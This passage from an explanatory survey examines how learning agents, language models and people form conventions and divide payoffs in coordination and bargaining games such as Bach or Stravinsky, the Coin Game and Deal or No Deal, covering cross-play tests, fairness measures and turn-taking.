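Agents can also learn a convention during play. Ni and colleagues describe a game with 16 rounds. In each round, one player, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with one of four letters. Bob guesses the number and then finds out whether he was right. Alice may use any of 24 codes, so Bob doesn't know the code at first, but he can learn it from the results of his guesses. Ni and colleagues found that a single Bob trained with a large pool of Alices tended to play in a fixed way. Their method instead groups similar partners, trains a specialist for each group and picks a specialist based on how a new partner plays.

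Sriraman and colleagues' ConventionPlay trains an agent to work with partners who can also adapt. At the first of three levels, agents learn one convention each. At the second, they learn to follow several conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with both kinds, so it has to find out whether a partner can switch to a better convention. In a 20-round matching game with a stubborn partner, the final agent tried other options for 3 to 6 rounds before giving in, while agents trained with most rival methods gave in within 3.

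When some conventions earned higher rewards than others, ConventionPlay lost up to 5% with stubborn partners and gained 10% to 50% with adaptable ones, according to the researchers' summary. Individual results varied more. In a simulated manufacturing task where every convention had a different value, the better version of ConventionPlay scored 54 with one group of adaptable partners, while the best rival scored 14. In an easier variant of the task with stubborn partners, it scored 74 and the best rival scored 81.

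Because the reward is shared, this testing of partners can't benefit one player at the other's expense. Each round that ConventionPlay spends trying to change its partner's choice lowers both players' reward by the same amount, and both gain equally if it succeeds.

### Language-model agents

Language models can read a game's rules and reason about them, so we might expect them to see when a convention is arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, lose 5 points to remove the wall, or take 1 point and end the game. Bob then guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also take half a point instead of guessing.

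Alice and Bob score 10 if they both take "light on" to mean "cat" or both take it to mean "dog", and the rules don't favour either code. If Bob shares Alice's code with probability s and always guesses, signalling scores 20s − 10 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so signalling is better only if s is above three quarters. Agents trained with Other-Play would remove the wall, because the method's random relabellings make the light meaningless.

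Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that play both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 in self-play. When the researchers paired programs written separately by the same model, the average fell to 2.41, with a standard error of 2.4. Pairs from different models averaged −0.51, about what Bob would get by guessing at random. Many programs relied on an order that seemed natural, but they chose different orders. Some matched "cat" with "on" because they put cat before dog and on before off. Others matched "cat" with "off" because they treated off as 0 and on as 1, which puts off first.

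More capable models aren't reliably better at this. When Hayler and colleagues had models play Alice directly instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% at its lowest setting to 74% at its highest. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, as if the copies were sure to share a code, but coordination got worse.

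Giving the models a short set of written principles for avoiding any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one raised the programs' average score across different models from −0.51 to 4.46. In a ten-round version of the game, where players had time to establish a code, the same principles lowered the score of paired GPT-5.2 agents from about 83 points to exactly 50, the score for taking the safe option every round. Outside such games, names and pictures can also give language models focal points that an analysis of symmetry alone would miss.

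### One reward leaves nothing to divide

In all these games, the two players' payoffs are equal by definition. If both get reward R from an outcome and d if they fail to coordinate, each gains g = R − d. The sum of the gains is 2g, the smaller gain is g, and the Nash product is g². Each player's fraction of its ideal gain is g divided by the largest possible g. As long as g isn't negative, all four quantities increase with g, so the utilitarian, egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree on every choice.

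On a graph of the players' payoffs, the feasible set in a shared-reward game is a segment of the diagonal, and its top end is the only efficient point. Multiplying one player's rewards by a positive constant changes the segment's slope but still leaves one efficient point. The players may miss that point through bad luck or incompatible conventions, but they can't disagree about whether to aim for it. A cross-play score in such a game can't measure fairness, because the players have no choice about how to divide the payoffs.

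In a game with a shared reward, an agent that cares only about itself has the same best policy as one that cares only about its partner, because any gain to one is an equal gain to the other. Neither can exploit the other, since lowering the other's payoff lowers its own. Good results in these games are therefore evidence only of skill and compatible conventions, no matter how many new partners the agent is tested with.

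A shared reward can also hide an unequal division of waiting that would matter outside the game. Hayler and colleagues include a game in which two agents meet at a narrow tunnel and one has to let the other through. They based it on a video of two Waymo driverless cars, each waiting for the other to go first. The pair loses one point every turn until both are through, so the score doesn't depend on who waits. This is a sensible way to study the deadlock, but passengers might care if their car always had to wait.

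Pooling the players' payoffs can hide an unequal split, as the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game shows. Suppose a designer rewards each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. Going to the Bach together is now worth 5 to each agent, and going to the Stravinsky together is worth 4. Every competent training run will settle on the Bach, so agents will score the maximum of 5 in both self-play and cross-play. In the original payoffs, however, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, with every partner. The pooled score is perfect even though a utilitarian would approve of this split and an egalitarian would not.

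### The symmetry idea in Bach or Stravinsky

We can also keep the payoffs separate and look for a solution based on the game's symmetries. In the symmetric game, the first player prefers the Bach, so swapping only the names of the concerts changes the game, but swapping the players as well leaves it unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues added swaps between players to Hu and colleagues' original method, but only for games with a shared reward, so applying the idea here goes beyond what either group set out to solve.

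Under this swap, "first player goes to the Bach" corresponds to "second player goes to the Stravinsky". Both amount to insisting on one's own favourite. Strangers who can't agree beforehand on whose favourite comes first, and who have no shared signal, can therefore choose only how often to insist. Let each insist with probability p. They meet if exactly one of them insists:

- The first insists and the second gives way with probability p(1 − p), and they get 3 and 2.
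- The second insists and the first gives way with probability p(1 − p), and they get 2 and 3.

Each player therefore expects 3p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) = 5p(1 − p). This is largest when p is ½, when the players meet half the time and average 1.25 each. If both followed the same coin flip, each would average 2.5.

Self-interested players won't keep insisting with probability ½. Against a partner who does, insisting earns 1.5 on average and giving way earns 1, so each player is tempted to insist more often. The two choices earn the same only when the partner insists with probability p such that 3(1 − p) = 2p. This gives the mixed equilibrium, where p = 3/5 and each player averages 1.2. Players who cared equally about both payoffs would not be tempted and could stay at ½. Selfishness therefore lowers each player's average payoff by 0.05, compared with 1.25 for the lack of a common coin.

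The two players' average payoffs are equal in both cases because the players are in mirror-image positions and behave alike, so the equality is no evidence that either cares about the other. A tester would need thousands of rounds to detect a difference of 0.05 in average payoff, since individual payoffs vary between 0 and 3. But if the tester recorded the players' choices, a couple of hundred rounds would usually be enough to distinguish players who insist 60% of the time from those who insist 50%.

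The equality also disappears once the players' positions are no longer symmetric. In the asymmetric game, the mixed equilibrium gives the first player 1.33 on average and the second 0.67, although both are just as self-interested as before. If they met repeatedly, they could take turns, but in a single meeting they again fail to coordinate more than half the time. A cross-play test of such a game has to report each player's payoff separately, as some experiments with bargaining games do.

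## Cross-play experiments in bargaining games

Stastny and colleagues ran cross-play tests in games where the agents' payoffs differ, which makes their work the closest there is to a direct test of whether fitting in with strangers shows fairness. The study, which they presented at two workshops in 2021, covers only four simple games and two learning methods. But its design separates two kinds of failure that an ordinary cross-play score would combine.

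### Four games and two ways to learn

The games differ in whether a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, and in whether there are rival ways to cooperate.

| Game | Temptation to betray | Rival ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

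"Iterated" means the same two players repeat the game many times. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. The pair scores highest if each player takes only coins of its own colour, but each can earn more for itself by taking both colours.

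The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game adds a dispute over how to divide the rewards. Two coins appear at a time. The players can pick up the Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can pick up the Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total reward but favours one player. If that player cares about equality, they would sometimes let the other take a Disagreement coin as compensation.

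One of the two learning methods is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its reward if its partner stayed the same. A LOLA learner also estimates how its change will affect the partner's next learning step, and favors changes that lead the partner to learn in ways that raise the LOLA learner's reward. The designer doesn't give it any principle of fairness.

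The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, does start from a principle. Lerer and Peysakhovich published the original version in 2017, and Stastny and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Choose a welfare function and train a cooperative policy for both players that maximises it.
2. Train a second policy that pushes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, follow the cooperative policy and track how much the partner gains by departing from its part.
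4. If the partner has gained too much, switch to the second policy for a while as punishment, then go back to cooperating.

The original version always maximised the sum of the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues had some agents maximise the sum and others maximise an "inequity-averse" formula, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, maximising the sum leads the players to always choose B, which gives them 4 and 1, while the inequity-averse formula leads them to always choose S, which gives them 2 each. In an earlier draft, they said they chose these formulas largely because standard learning methods can maximise them.

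They then compared scores in self-play, cross-play between agents with the same welfare function, and cross-play between agents with different ones. If agents from separate training runs share a welfare function but score lower than in self-play, the cause must be some arbitrary habit picked up in training. Any further drop when the welfare functions differ is due to normative disagreement.

### Full marks for any listed principle

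To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues needed a common score. Their NormalizedScore avoids taking sides between principles by judging each outcome by every welfare function on a list and keeping the best result:

NormalizedScore(x) = the largest value, over all listed w, of [w(x) − w(d)] / [w(best) − w(d)].

Here x is the outcome the pair reached, d is the outcome when cooperation fails, and "best" is the feasible outcome that scores highest under w. A pair gets 0 if it fails to cooperate and 1 if it reaches the best feasible outcome under at least one formula on the list.

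A pair doesn't get a full score just for reaching a stable and efficient outcome. In the earlier game with equilibria of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the payoffs in the second equilibrium add up to 12, compared with 25 in the first, so it scores 48% by the utilitarian formula and less by the inequity-averse one.

But the score doesn't show who got what. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 100%. A first player who gets every partner to choose Bach scores 100% whether it is a sincere utilitarian or only wants the 4. The score also depends on which rules are on the list. Nash's rule wasn't on it, and the fair coin flip between these outcomes that Nash's rule selects scores only 90% by the utilitarian formula. The coin flip's score under the inequity-averse formula depends on how heavily the designer penalises inequality.

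The score also belongs to the pair, so when it is 0 we can't tell which agent was at fault, or whether either was.

### Two fair agents who get nothing

In the two games with a single way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated with partners from other training runs. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair of LOLA agents did. In the two games with rival ways to cooperate, scores fell slightly when the paired agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

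The draft gives the payoffs in iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, averaged over 40 training runs or 40 random pairings.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
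| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents lost about half their payoffs with new partners, much like the agents in the imaginary laboratory, where half the runs settled on B and the other half on S. Each LOLA agent could remember only the previous round, so in practice the only efficient patterns were always B, always S, and alternating between them, and different runs settled on different patterns.

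This failure can hardly be called a disagreement about fairness. Nobody gave the LOLA agents a fairness principle to follow, and Stastny and colleagues sorted them by welfare function only afterwards, based on the outcome each pair had reached. They also expect LOLA agents to fail in the symmetric game, where impartial people would have little to disagree about.

The designers of the tit-for-tat agents gave them different principles. The utilitarian agent keeps choosing B and the inequity-averse agent keeps choosing S, so they never coordinate. The punishment rule doesn't help because it responds to partners who gain by breaking the agreement, and neither agent gains by failing to coordinate.

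Stastny and colleagues tested this pairing with the agents in both seat orders. With the utilitarian in the first seat, each agent holds out for the concert it would enjoy more, which could look like selfishness. With the seats swapped, the utilitarian holds out for a concert that gives it 1 instead of 2, and the inequity-averse agent holds out for one that gives it 2 instead of 4. Both still get 0, but a tester would be wrong to read that score as a sign of greed, because each agent is insisting on the outcome that is better for its partner.

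The mismatch is unsurprising, but the experiment also shows that methods designed to produce cooperation, which work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, do nothing to fix it.

The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game is less predictable. The appendix to the published paper has a table of cross-play scores for the tit-for-tat agents, including "flexible" ones that accept either welfare function. The rows apparently show the first player's principle and the columns the second player's.

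| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different principles scored only 0.12 when the first player was utilitarian and the second was inequity-averse, but 0.92 when the principles were swapped. Stastny and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it would make sense if the first player gains more from Cooperation coins. An inequity-averse second player would then take some Disagreement coins as compensation, and a utilitarian first player would treat this as betrayal and punish it. Stastny and colleagues did see agents punish partners who were following an impartial principle. With the principles swapped, the first player would let its partner take compensation, but the partner wouldn't want any, so no conflict would arise.

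Two agents with different principles of fairness can therefore still work well together if neither demands anything the other refuses to give. A tester who tried only the second arrangement would think the disagreement was harmless.

Some details of the training weaken the evidence. In Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained to maximise the sum learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. That was reasonable in a study of what happens when principles differ, but these agents also show that a designer can't rely on an agent to follow the principle it was given. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents reached fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled the slightly less equal ones "utilitarian", and mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. The sharp drop in that game therefore comes from the tit-for-tat agents alone.

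There seems to be no direct replication of these experiments. Later researchers have mostly worked on the problems they raise, using other games.

### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues proposed agents with norm-adaptive policies, which follow different norms depending on what has happened so far in the game. They define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, a way to detect departures from them, and a punishment.

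Their version extends the tit-for-tat method from one welfare function to a list. The agent begins with one function from the list. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own list. It punishes the partner only if a different welfare function doesn't explain the behaviour.

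Suppose two flexible agents play iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Each picks one of two principles at random, and both pick again after every mismatch. They have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so on average they mismatch once before they settle. In the experiments, flexible agents came close to the efficient frontier, and coordination broke down only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

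Results in the bargaining Coin Game are similar, with some exceptions. Making either agent flexible raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. Stastny and colleagues say that adding flexibility should leave both players at least as well off, but some scores in the table fell. Two utilitarians scored 0.82, but only 0.69 when the second became flexible. The drop could be noise, since the table has no margins of error, or the flexible agent may have misread its partner.

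Flexible agents remain exploitable. A partner who accepts only one norm always gets it, because the flexible agent keeps drawing norms until the two match. In the draft, Stastny and colleagues compare this to a case from Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A board authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and then can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to a higher price.

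As with Bully in the game of chicken, how much an agent gains by being stubborn depends on its partners. Suppose a first player meets second players of whom a fraction f are flexible and the rest insist on S. If the first player insists on B, it averages 4f. If it is flexible, it gets an average of 3 with flexible partners and 2 with the others, for an overall average of 2 + f. Insisting therefore gives a higher average payoff when more than two thirds of the partners are flexible. At f = 0.8, the stubborn agent averages 3.2 and its partners average 0.8, while the flexible agent averages 2.8 and its partners average 1.6. A test that ranked agents by their own payoffs would put the stubborn agent first, but the NormalizedScore would rank the flexible agent higher, with 100% to the stubborn agent's 80%.

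Stastny and colleagues also give a general argument that no clever design can remove this trade-off. Suppose a utilitarian first player meets an egalitarian second player, and each one's policy is stable when it plays with a partner who shares its principle. Two egalitarians get 2 each. If the utilitarian could average more than 2 against the egalitarian second player, then an egalitarian first player would also gain by becoming stubborn, and the egalitarian pair wouldn't be stable. The utilitarian therefore gets at most 2. By the same reasoning, the egalitarian gets at most 1, its payoff when both players are utilitarian. (The paper states this limit more broadly than the argument supports, but it holds here because each agent follows the principle that favours it.)

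These limits mean that the pair can meet at most two thirds of the time, with those meetings split equally between the two concerts. To meet more often, one of them would have to yield so much that its partner would profit from being stubborn. This holds even if the agents can talk beforehand. If each agent never forgives the other's first departure, both can end up with nothing.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a way to make this failure less severe. Players act through computer programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs' first choices clash, each has a set of better outcomes it would accept, and they move to one that is in both sets. They still need a rule for choosing among the outcomes they both accept, but agreeing on that rule is a pure coordination problem, so it doesn't restart the bargaining. Under the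 paper's assumptions, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, that means 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, the same limit as in the previous argument. This is much better than 0 each, though both would do better still with a fair coin.

Learning agents may need to adapt to their partners in order to cooperate, but adapting also exposes them to exploitation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents trained with a varied pool of partners learned to work out during the game what sort of partner they had, and they came to cooperate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers removed the pool, or told the agents at the start who their partner was, the agents ended up betraying each other. Extorters had learned to exploit this same ability to adapt. But the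 Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, so the experiment doesn't show which one such agents would settle on if there were several.

### Trained negotiators and human partners

In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) tested trained AI agents in negotiations with people. In their game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 to each player. They take turns making proposals, and both get 0 if they haven't agreed after ten turns.

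Li and colleagues trained most of their agents by building up a population of policies. They started with a simple policy for each side, trained a strong reply to a mixture of the other side's policies, added it to the population, and repeated. During a negotiation, an agent also guessed its partner's values and simulated how the talks might continue. Some agents judged the simulated outcomes by their own payoff, and others by the Nash product.

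The researchers chose four of these agents, from more than 100, based on their games with other agents. Two had earned the most for themselves, one ("Coop") had produced the largest total payoff, and one ("Fair") had produced the least inequality. Coop and Fair both used the Nash product in their simulations. A fifth agent learned by ordinary self-play. The table shows the average payoffs when these agents negotiated with people, who earned real money for their points.

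| Agent | Agent's payoff | Human's payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 | 38.12 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 28.10 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 33.13 |
| Coop | 6.17 | 6.71 | 41.35 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 44.23 |

People playing other people averaged 6.93. Judging the agents only by their own payoffs would put the self-play agent first and Fair third, though the 95% confidence intervals for those two payoffs overlap. Their partners' payoffs differed more clearly, with 95% confidence intervals of 5.37 to 6.40 for people playing the self-play agent and 6.89 to 7.87 for people playing Fair. Li and colleagues suggest that the self-play agent did well by aggressively pushing down its partners' payoffs.

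Fair has the highest Nash product of the five, but it also has the largest gap between the two average payoffs. People got 1.41 more than Fair on average, while the self-play agent got 0.64 more than people. Fair was named for reaching equal outcomes with other agents, but it didn't reach them with people. This may be generosity, or it may be another drawback of flexibility, with people holding out for more than Fair's training partners had. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a record of who made concessions and when might.

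Coop's Nash product fell from 44.51 in games among agents to 41.35 in games with people, perhaps because it had learned conventions that only agents used. The self-play agent's product rose from 23.48 to 38.12, so a poor score among agents didn't predict an equally poor one with people.

More recent experiments with language models also suggest that strangers don't always do worse. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had models negotiate with copies of themselves and with other models. When their goals conflicted most, GPT-5 Mini reached 68.2% joint efficiency with a copy of itself and Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.7% with a copy of itself, but the two reached 79.8% together. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank as the goals became more compatible, and weaker models then began to worsen the results of stronger ones.

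This doesn't contradict Stastny and colleagues, because two copies of a language model haven't trained together as partners and so have no private convention to lose when one is replaced. Two copies may also share bad habits. Neither joint efficiency nor the NormalizedScore shows which model got more.

### An agent that keeps payoffs equal

A stubborn agent protects itself by insisting on one outcome. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent, called an enforcer, that instead protects itself by making sure both players get about the same payoff, whatever its partner does.

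Tit-for-tat already does this in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The partner can pull ahead by 5 points with one betrayal, but tit-for-tat then betrays until the partner cooperates again, and in that round it wins the 5 points back. The partner can never be more than 5 points ahead, so over a long game their average scores are practically equal.

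McAvoy and colleagues extended this to games whose circumstances change from round to round. They look for a function ψ that works like a running account of how far the enforcer's current move puts it ahead. If λ is the probability that the game continues for another round, the account has to satisfy

enforcer's reward − partner's reward = ψ(now) − λψ(next) − (1 − λ)ψ(start),

where ψ(next) and ψ(start) are averages over the enforcer's possible moves and the possible states of the game. When we add this up over a whole game, giving later rounds less weight because the game may end before they arrive, each "next" cancels the following round's "now". What remains of the account is cancelled by the "start" terms. The expected difference in payoffs is therefore zero, whatever the partner does.

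The enforcer learns such a strategy from experience. One neural network chooses its moves and another estimates ψ. After each round, the enforcer adjusts both networks to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, McAvoy and colleagues trained an enforcer against 100 random partners in succession, and it learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Whatever a partner then did, the two players earned nearly equal payoffs, ranging from about 1 each to about 3 each.

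On that line, a selfish partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's by the same amount, so its best plan is to cooperate. In another game, players could give up 1 to give their partner 3, or give up 2.5 to give 4. An enforcer gave its partner a reason to choose the smaller gift, which leaves each player with 2 instead of 1.5 when both choose it.

The method requires a partner that tries to improve its own payoff and is competent enough to learn how. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where most rounds gave no payoff, some learning partners quickly reached full cooperation while others struggled. The enforcer also has to stick to its strategy whatever happens. McAvoy and colleagues limited the study to games in which the players are interchangeable overall, so they can treat equal payoffs as a stand-in for fairness. All their test games were social dilemmas with no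 dispute about which efficient outcome to choose.

In those games, the enforcer largely avoids the trade-off between robustness and exploitability. No partner can get ahead of it for long, and it cooperates fully with any partner that tries to do well.

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is harder. Meeting at the Bach puts the first player 3 ahead, and no other outcome puts the second player ahead, so later rounds can't close the gap. The payoffs stay equal only if the players never meet at the Bach. An enforcer would therefore always choose S, as the inequity-averse agents did. It would get 2 with a selfish learner, who would soon give in, and 0 with a committed utilitarian. The method can hold payoffs to ratios other than equality, but somebody has to choose the ratio, and the two principles lead to different choices.

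The idea looks more promising in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, which McAvoy and colleagues didn't test. An agent could choose B until its partner also chooses B, then S until its partner also chooses S, and so on. The players' totals would never differ by more than 1, and a partner would do best by going along, which would give each player an average of 2.5. But if both agents followed this rule and one began with B and the other with S, they would keep choosing different options forever. They would still need a convention for whose turn comes first, even though they agree completely about what is fair.

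## Turn-taking and dominance in repeated games

If the friends choosing a concert meet every week, they can settle into dominance, where they always go to the same concert and one of them always gets their favourite, or turn-taking, where they alternate between concerts. Over ten weeks of the symmetric game, always going to the Bach gives them total payoffs of 30 and 20, while alternating gives them 25 each.

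Both patterns give a total of 50, and neither friend can gain by breaking either one alone. A newcomer who knows the pattern will also match every time in both. The patterns differ only in who gains.

### Deciding who goes first

Two strangers can set up turn-taking without speaking to each other:

1. Each flips a private coin to choose a concert, and they keep doing this until they match.
2. After that, each always goes to the concert they didn't attend together last time.

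Two players can flip coins to choose an option until their choices match, then take turns getting their favourite. They have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so on average they lose one round. Luck decides whose favourite comes first, but after that their totals never differ by more than 1 point. Over ten rounds each player averages about 22.5 points, compared with 12.5 if both flipped coins in every round.

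A selfish player can cheat a little by insisting on its favourite option in the first step. If its partner flips a coin, the two match just as quickly as if both had flipped, and the first match is always the one the selfish player prefers. But the partner's turn comes next, so the selfish player gains at most half a point on average over the whole game.

The opening matters much more under dominance, where whoever gets their favourite first will always get it. Suppose the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and two self-interested players each insist on their favourite with the same probability until they match. If they will take turns afterwards, the equilibrium probability is 53%, and they lose about one round. Under dominance, it rises to 84%, and they lose nearly three rounds on average if the game lasts that long. Out of a possible 25 points, each player expects 22.7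 with turn-taking and 19.6 with dominance. Dominance is as efficient as turn-taking once it is in place, but it gives self-interested players more reason to insist on their favourite at the start.

The protocol fails if the partner has a different habit, such as repeating whatever last worked. After the two match at the Bach, the turn-taker goes to the Stravinsky while the partner goes back to the Bach. If neither gives way, they match only every other round, always at the Bach. If the turn-taker prefers the Bach, its attempt to be fair cuts its average payoff from 3 to 1.5 and its partner's from 2 to 1.

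Two repeaters or two turn-takers would have done well together. Treutlein and colleagues found the same clash between repeating and switching in their game with two identical levers. Even two turn-takers who both want an equal split match only half the time if one switches every round and the other every two rounds. Alternation is a convention, and an agent can fail at it just because its partner happens to have different habits.

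### The Battle of the Exes

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied which pattern people settle on. In their game, the Battle of the Exes, a separated couple take their coffee breaks at the same time. One of the two nearby cafés has better coffee, but if they choose the same café, neither enjoys the break. Players gain by choosing different options, but if we swap the names of one player's choices, the game has the same structure as symmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

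The researchers recruited 284 pairs of people online, and each pair played together for 50 or 60 rounds. In each round, both players steered a marker on a screen toward one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for others. If both players reached the same target, neither earned anything. The higher-paying target was placed at the top or bottom at random each round. In the "ballistic" version, players chose a target in advance and couldn't change course. In the "dynamic" version, they saw each other move and could turn at any time.

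Hawkins and Goldstone used three measures:

- Efficiency is the money a pair earned as a fraction of what it could have earned.
- Fairness is the number of better prizes won by the player who got fewer of them, divided by the number won by the other.
- Stability is how well one round's outcome predicts the next. They measured it by average surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability given what came before, so lower numbers mean more stable play.

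| | Ballistic, 1 v 2 cents | Ballistic, 1 v 4 cents | Dynamic, 1 v 2 cents | Dynamic, 1 v 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

People avoided each other far more often than they would have by choosing independently at random. In the mixed equilibrium of the single round, players would go to different targets only 44% of the time with the smaller prize gap and 32% with the larger one. People avoided each other even more often when they could see each other move, because a player on a collision course could turn away and take the smaller prize.

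Pairs in the dynamic, high-stakes game shared the better prize less equally, on average, than they would have by chance. Their fairness scores averaged 0.69. They avoided a collision in about 42 of their 50 rounds, and if a coin toss had decided who won the better prize in each of those, fairness would have averaged about 0.79. The average is misleading because the scores tended to cluster at two extremes. Some pairs shared the better prize almost equally, while in others one player kept most of it.

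The gap between the prizes affected stability. When players could see each other move, pairs playing for the larger gap fought harder at first, with both players heading for the better target for longer before one turned away. About a third of the way through, they were already fighting less than the low-stakes pairs, and their play was more predictable. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that when little is at stake, people can sort out each round as it comes, so they have less need for a lasting convention.

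Some pairs found a third pattern, in which each player always went to the same side of the screen. Because the better target appeared on a random side, this divided it between them over time, just as the friends' shared coin would. The pattern was more common in the ballistic game. A tester who recorded only the winners would see an unpredictable sequence and might miss the convention. Hawkins and Goldstone therefore measured stability both by who won and by who went where, and used the lower of the two surprisal values.

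Every pair in this experiment stayed together throughout. Hawkins and Goldstone point out that turn-taking depends on remembering the previous round, so it is unclear how well it would work if players met a new partner each time. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, offer some evidence from a colour-matching game in which pairs developed rankings of colours. When experienced players were paired with newcomers, the new pairs formed a convention faster, but it wasn't a copy of the experienced player's old one. The experienced players seem to have brought some skill at making conventions. The rankings were arbitrary, though, and someone who benefited from an old convention might try harder to keep it.

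### Learning agents in the same game

Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, built agents to reproduce these human results. Each agent had two layers. A reactive layer, which did not learn, steered the agent toward prizes and away from the other agent. An adaptive layer learned whether to go for the better prize, go for the smaller one or leave the decision to the reactive layer. Its only information about the past was whether the agent had won the better prize, won the smaller prize or tied in the previous round.

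The agents developed both turn-taking and dominance, most often and for longest in the dynamic game, where they could change direction, when the prize gap was large. Human play was also most stable under these conditions. The agents' efficiency in the dynamic game was 0.86 with the smaller gap and 0.88 with the larger, about the same as people's. In the ballistic game, where the agents could not use their reflexes, it was 0.45 and 0.46, lower than two players would get by choosing at random.

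The agents' fairness scores were almost identical to people's in all four conditions, but Freire and colleagues had searched for settings that fitted the human data, which weakens this evidence. The agents' play was also much less predictable than people's, with surprisal between 1.09 and 1.18.

Freire and colleagues switched off the layers one at a time to see what each contributed. Agents with only reflexes avoided ties in about half their rounds but had the highest fairness scores of any version, 0.71 and 0.74. If coin tosses had decided who won 23 successful rounds, the score would have averaged 0.73. These agents had no way to learn to take turns, so chance probably explains their equality.

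Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019) used a simpler learner, Q-learning, in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*. A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts its estimates based on the results. These agents settled into turn-taking or into dominance by one side.

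In the ballistic game, ordinary Q-learners could always reach turn-taking, but only if they valued the future almost as much as the present (a discount factor above 0.995), changed their estimates fairly slowly and played more than 100,000 rounds. Human pairs took about 25 rounds. In the dynamic game, ordinary learners learned to change direction endlessly to put off the decision, so the researchers had to impose a time limit.

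Turn-taking appeared much sooner when each agent minded being behind. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla call this loss aversion, although it is closer to envy. An agent's reward became

its own prize − α × (partner's total over the last two rounds − its own total),

with no deduction when the agent was level or ahead. Suppose the prizes are 2 and 1 and α is 0.5. An agent that always gets the smaller prize has 2 points over two rounds while its partner has 4. The deduction is 1, which leaves it with nothing, no more than it would get from endless ties. It therefore has no reason to keep giving way. If the two take turns, each has 3 points over any two rounds, so neither loses anything.

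With this change, turn-taking became the only outcome in many of the settings tested, and it became possible in the dynamic game. The agents didn't mind being ahead, so none of them was generous. Pairing two agents that each refused to be left behind was enough to produce equal sharing, although some pairs tied forever instead. If such an agent played with a partner that never gives way, it would have little reason to accept the smaller prize and might get nothing.

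### One jar of honey

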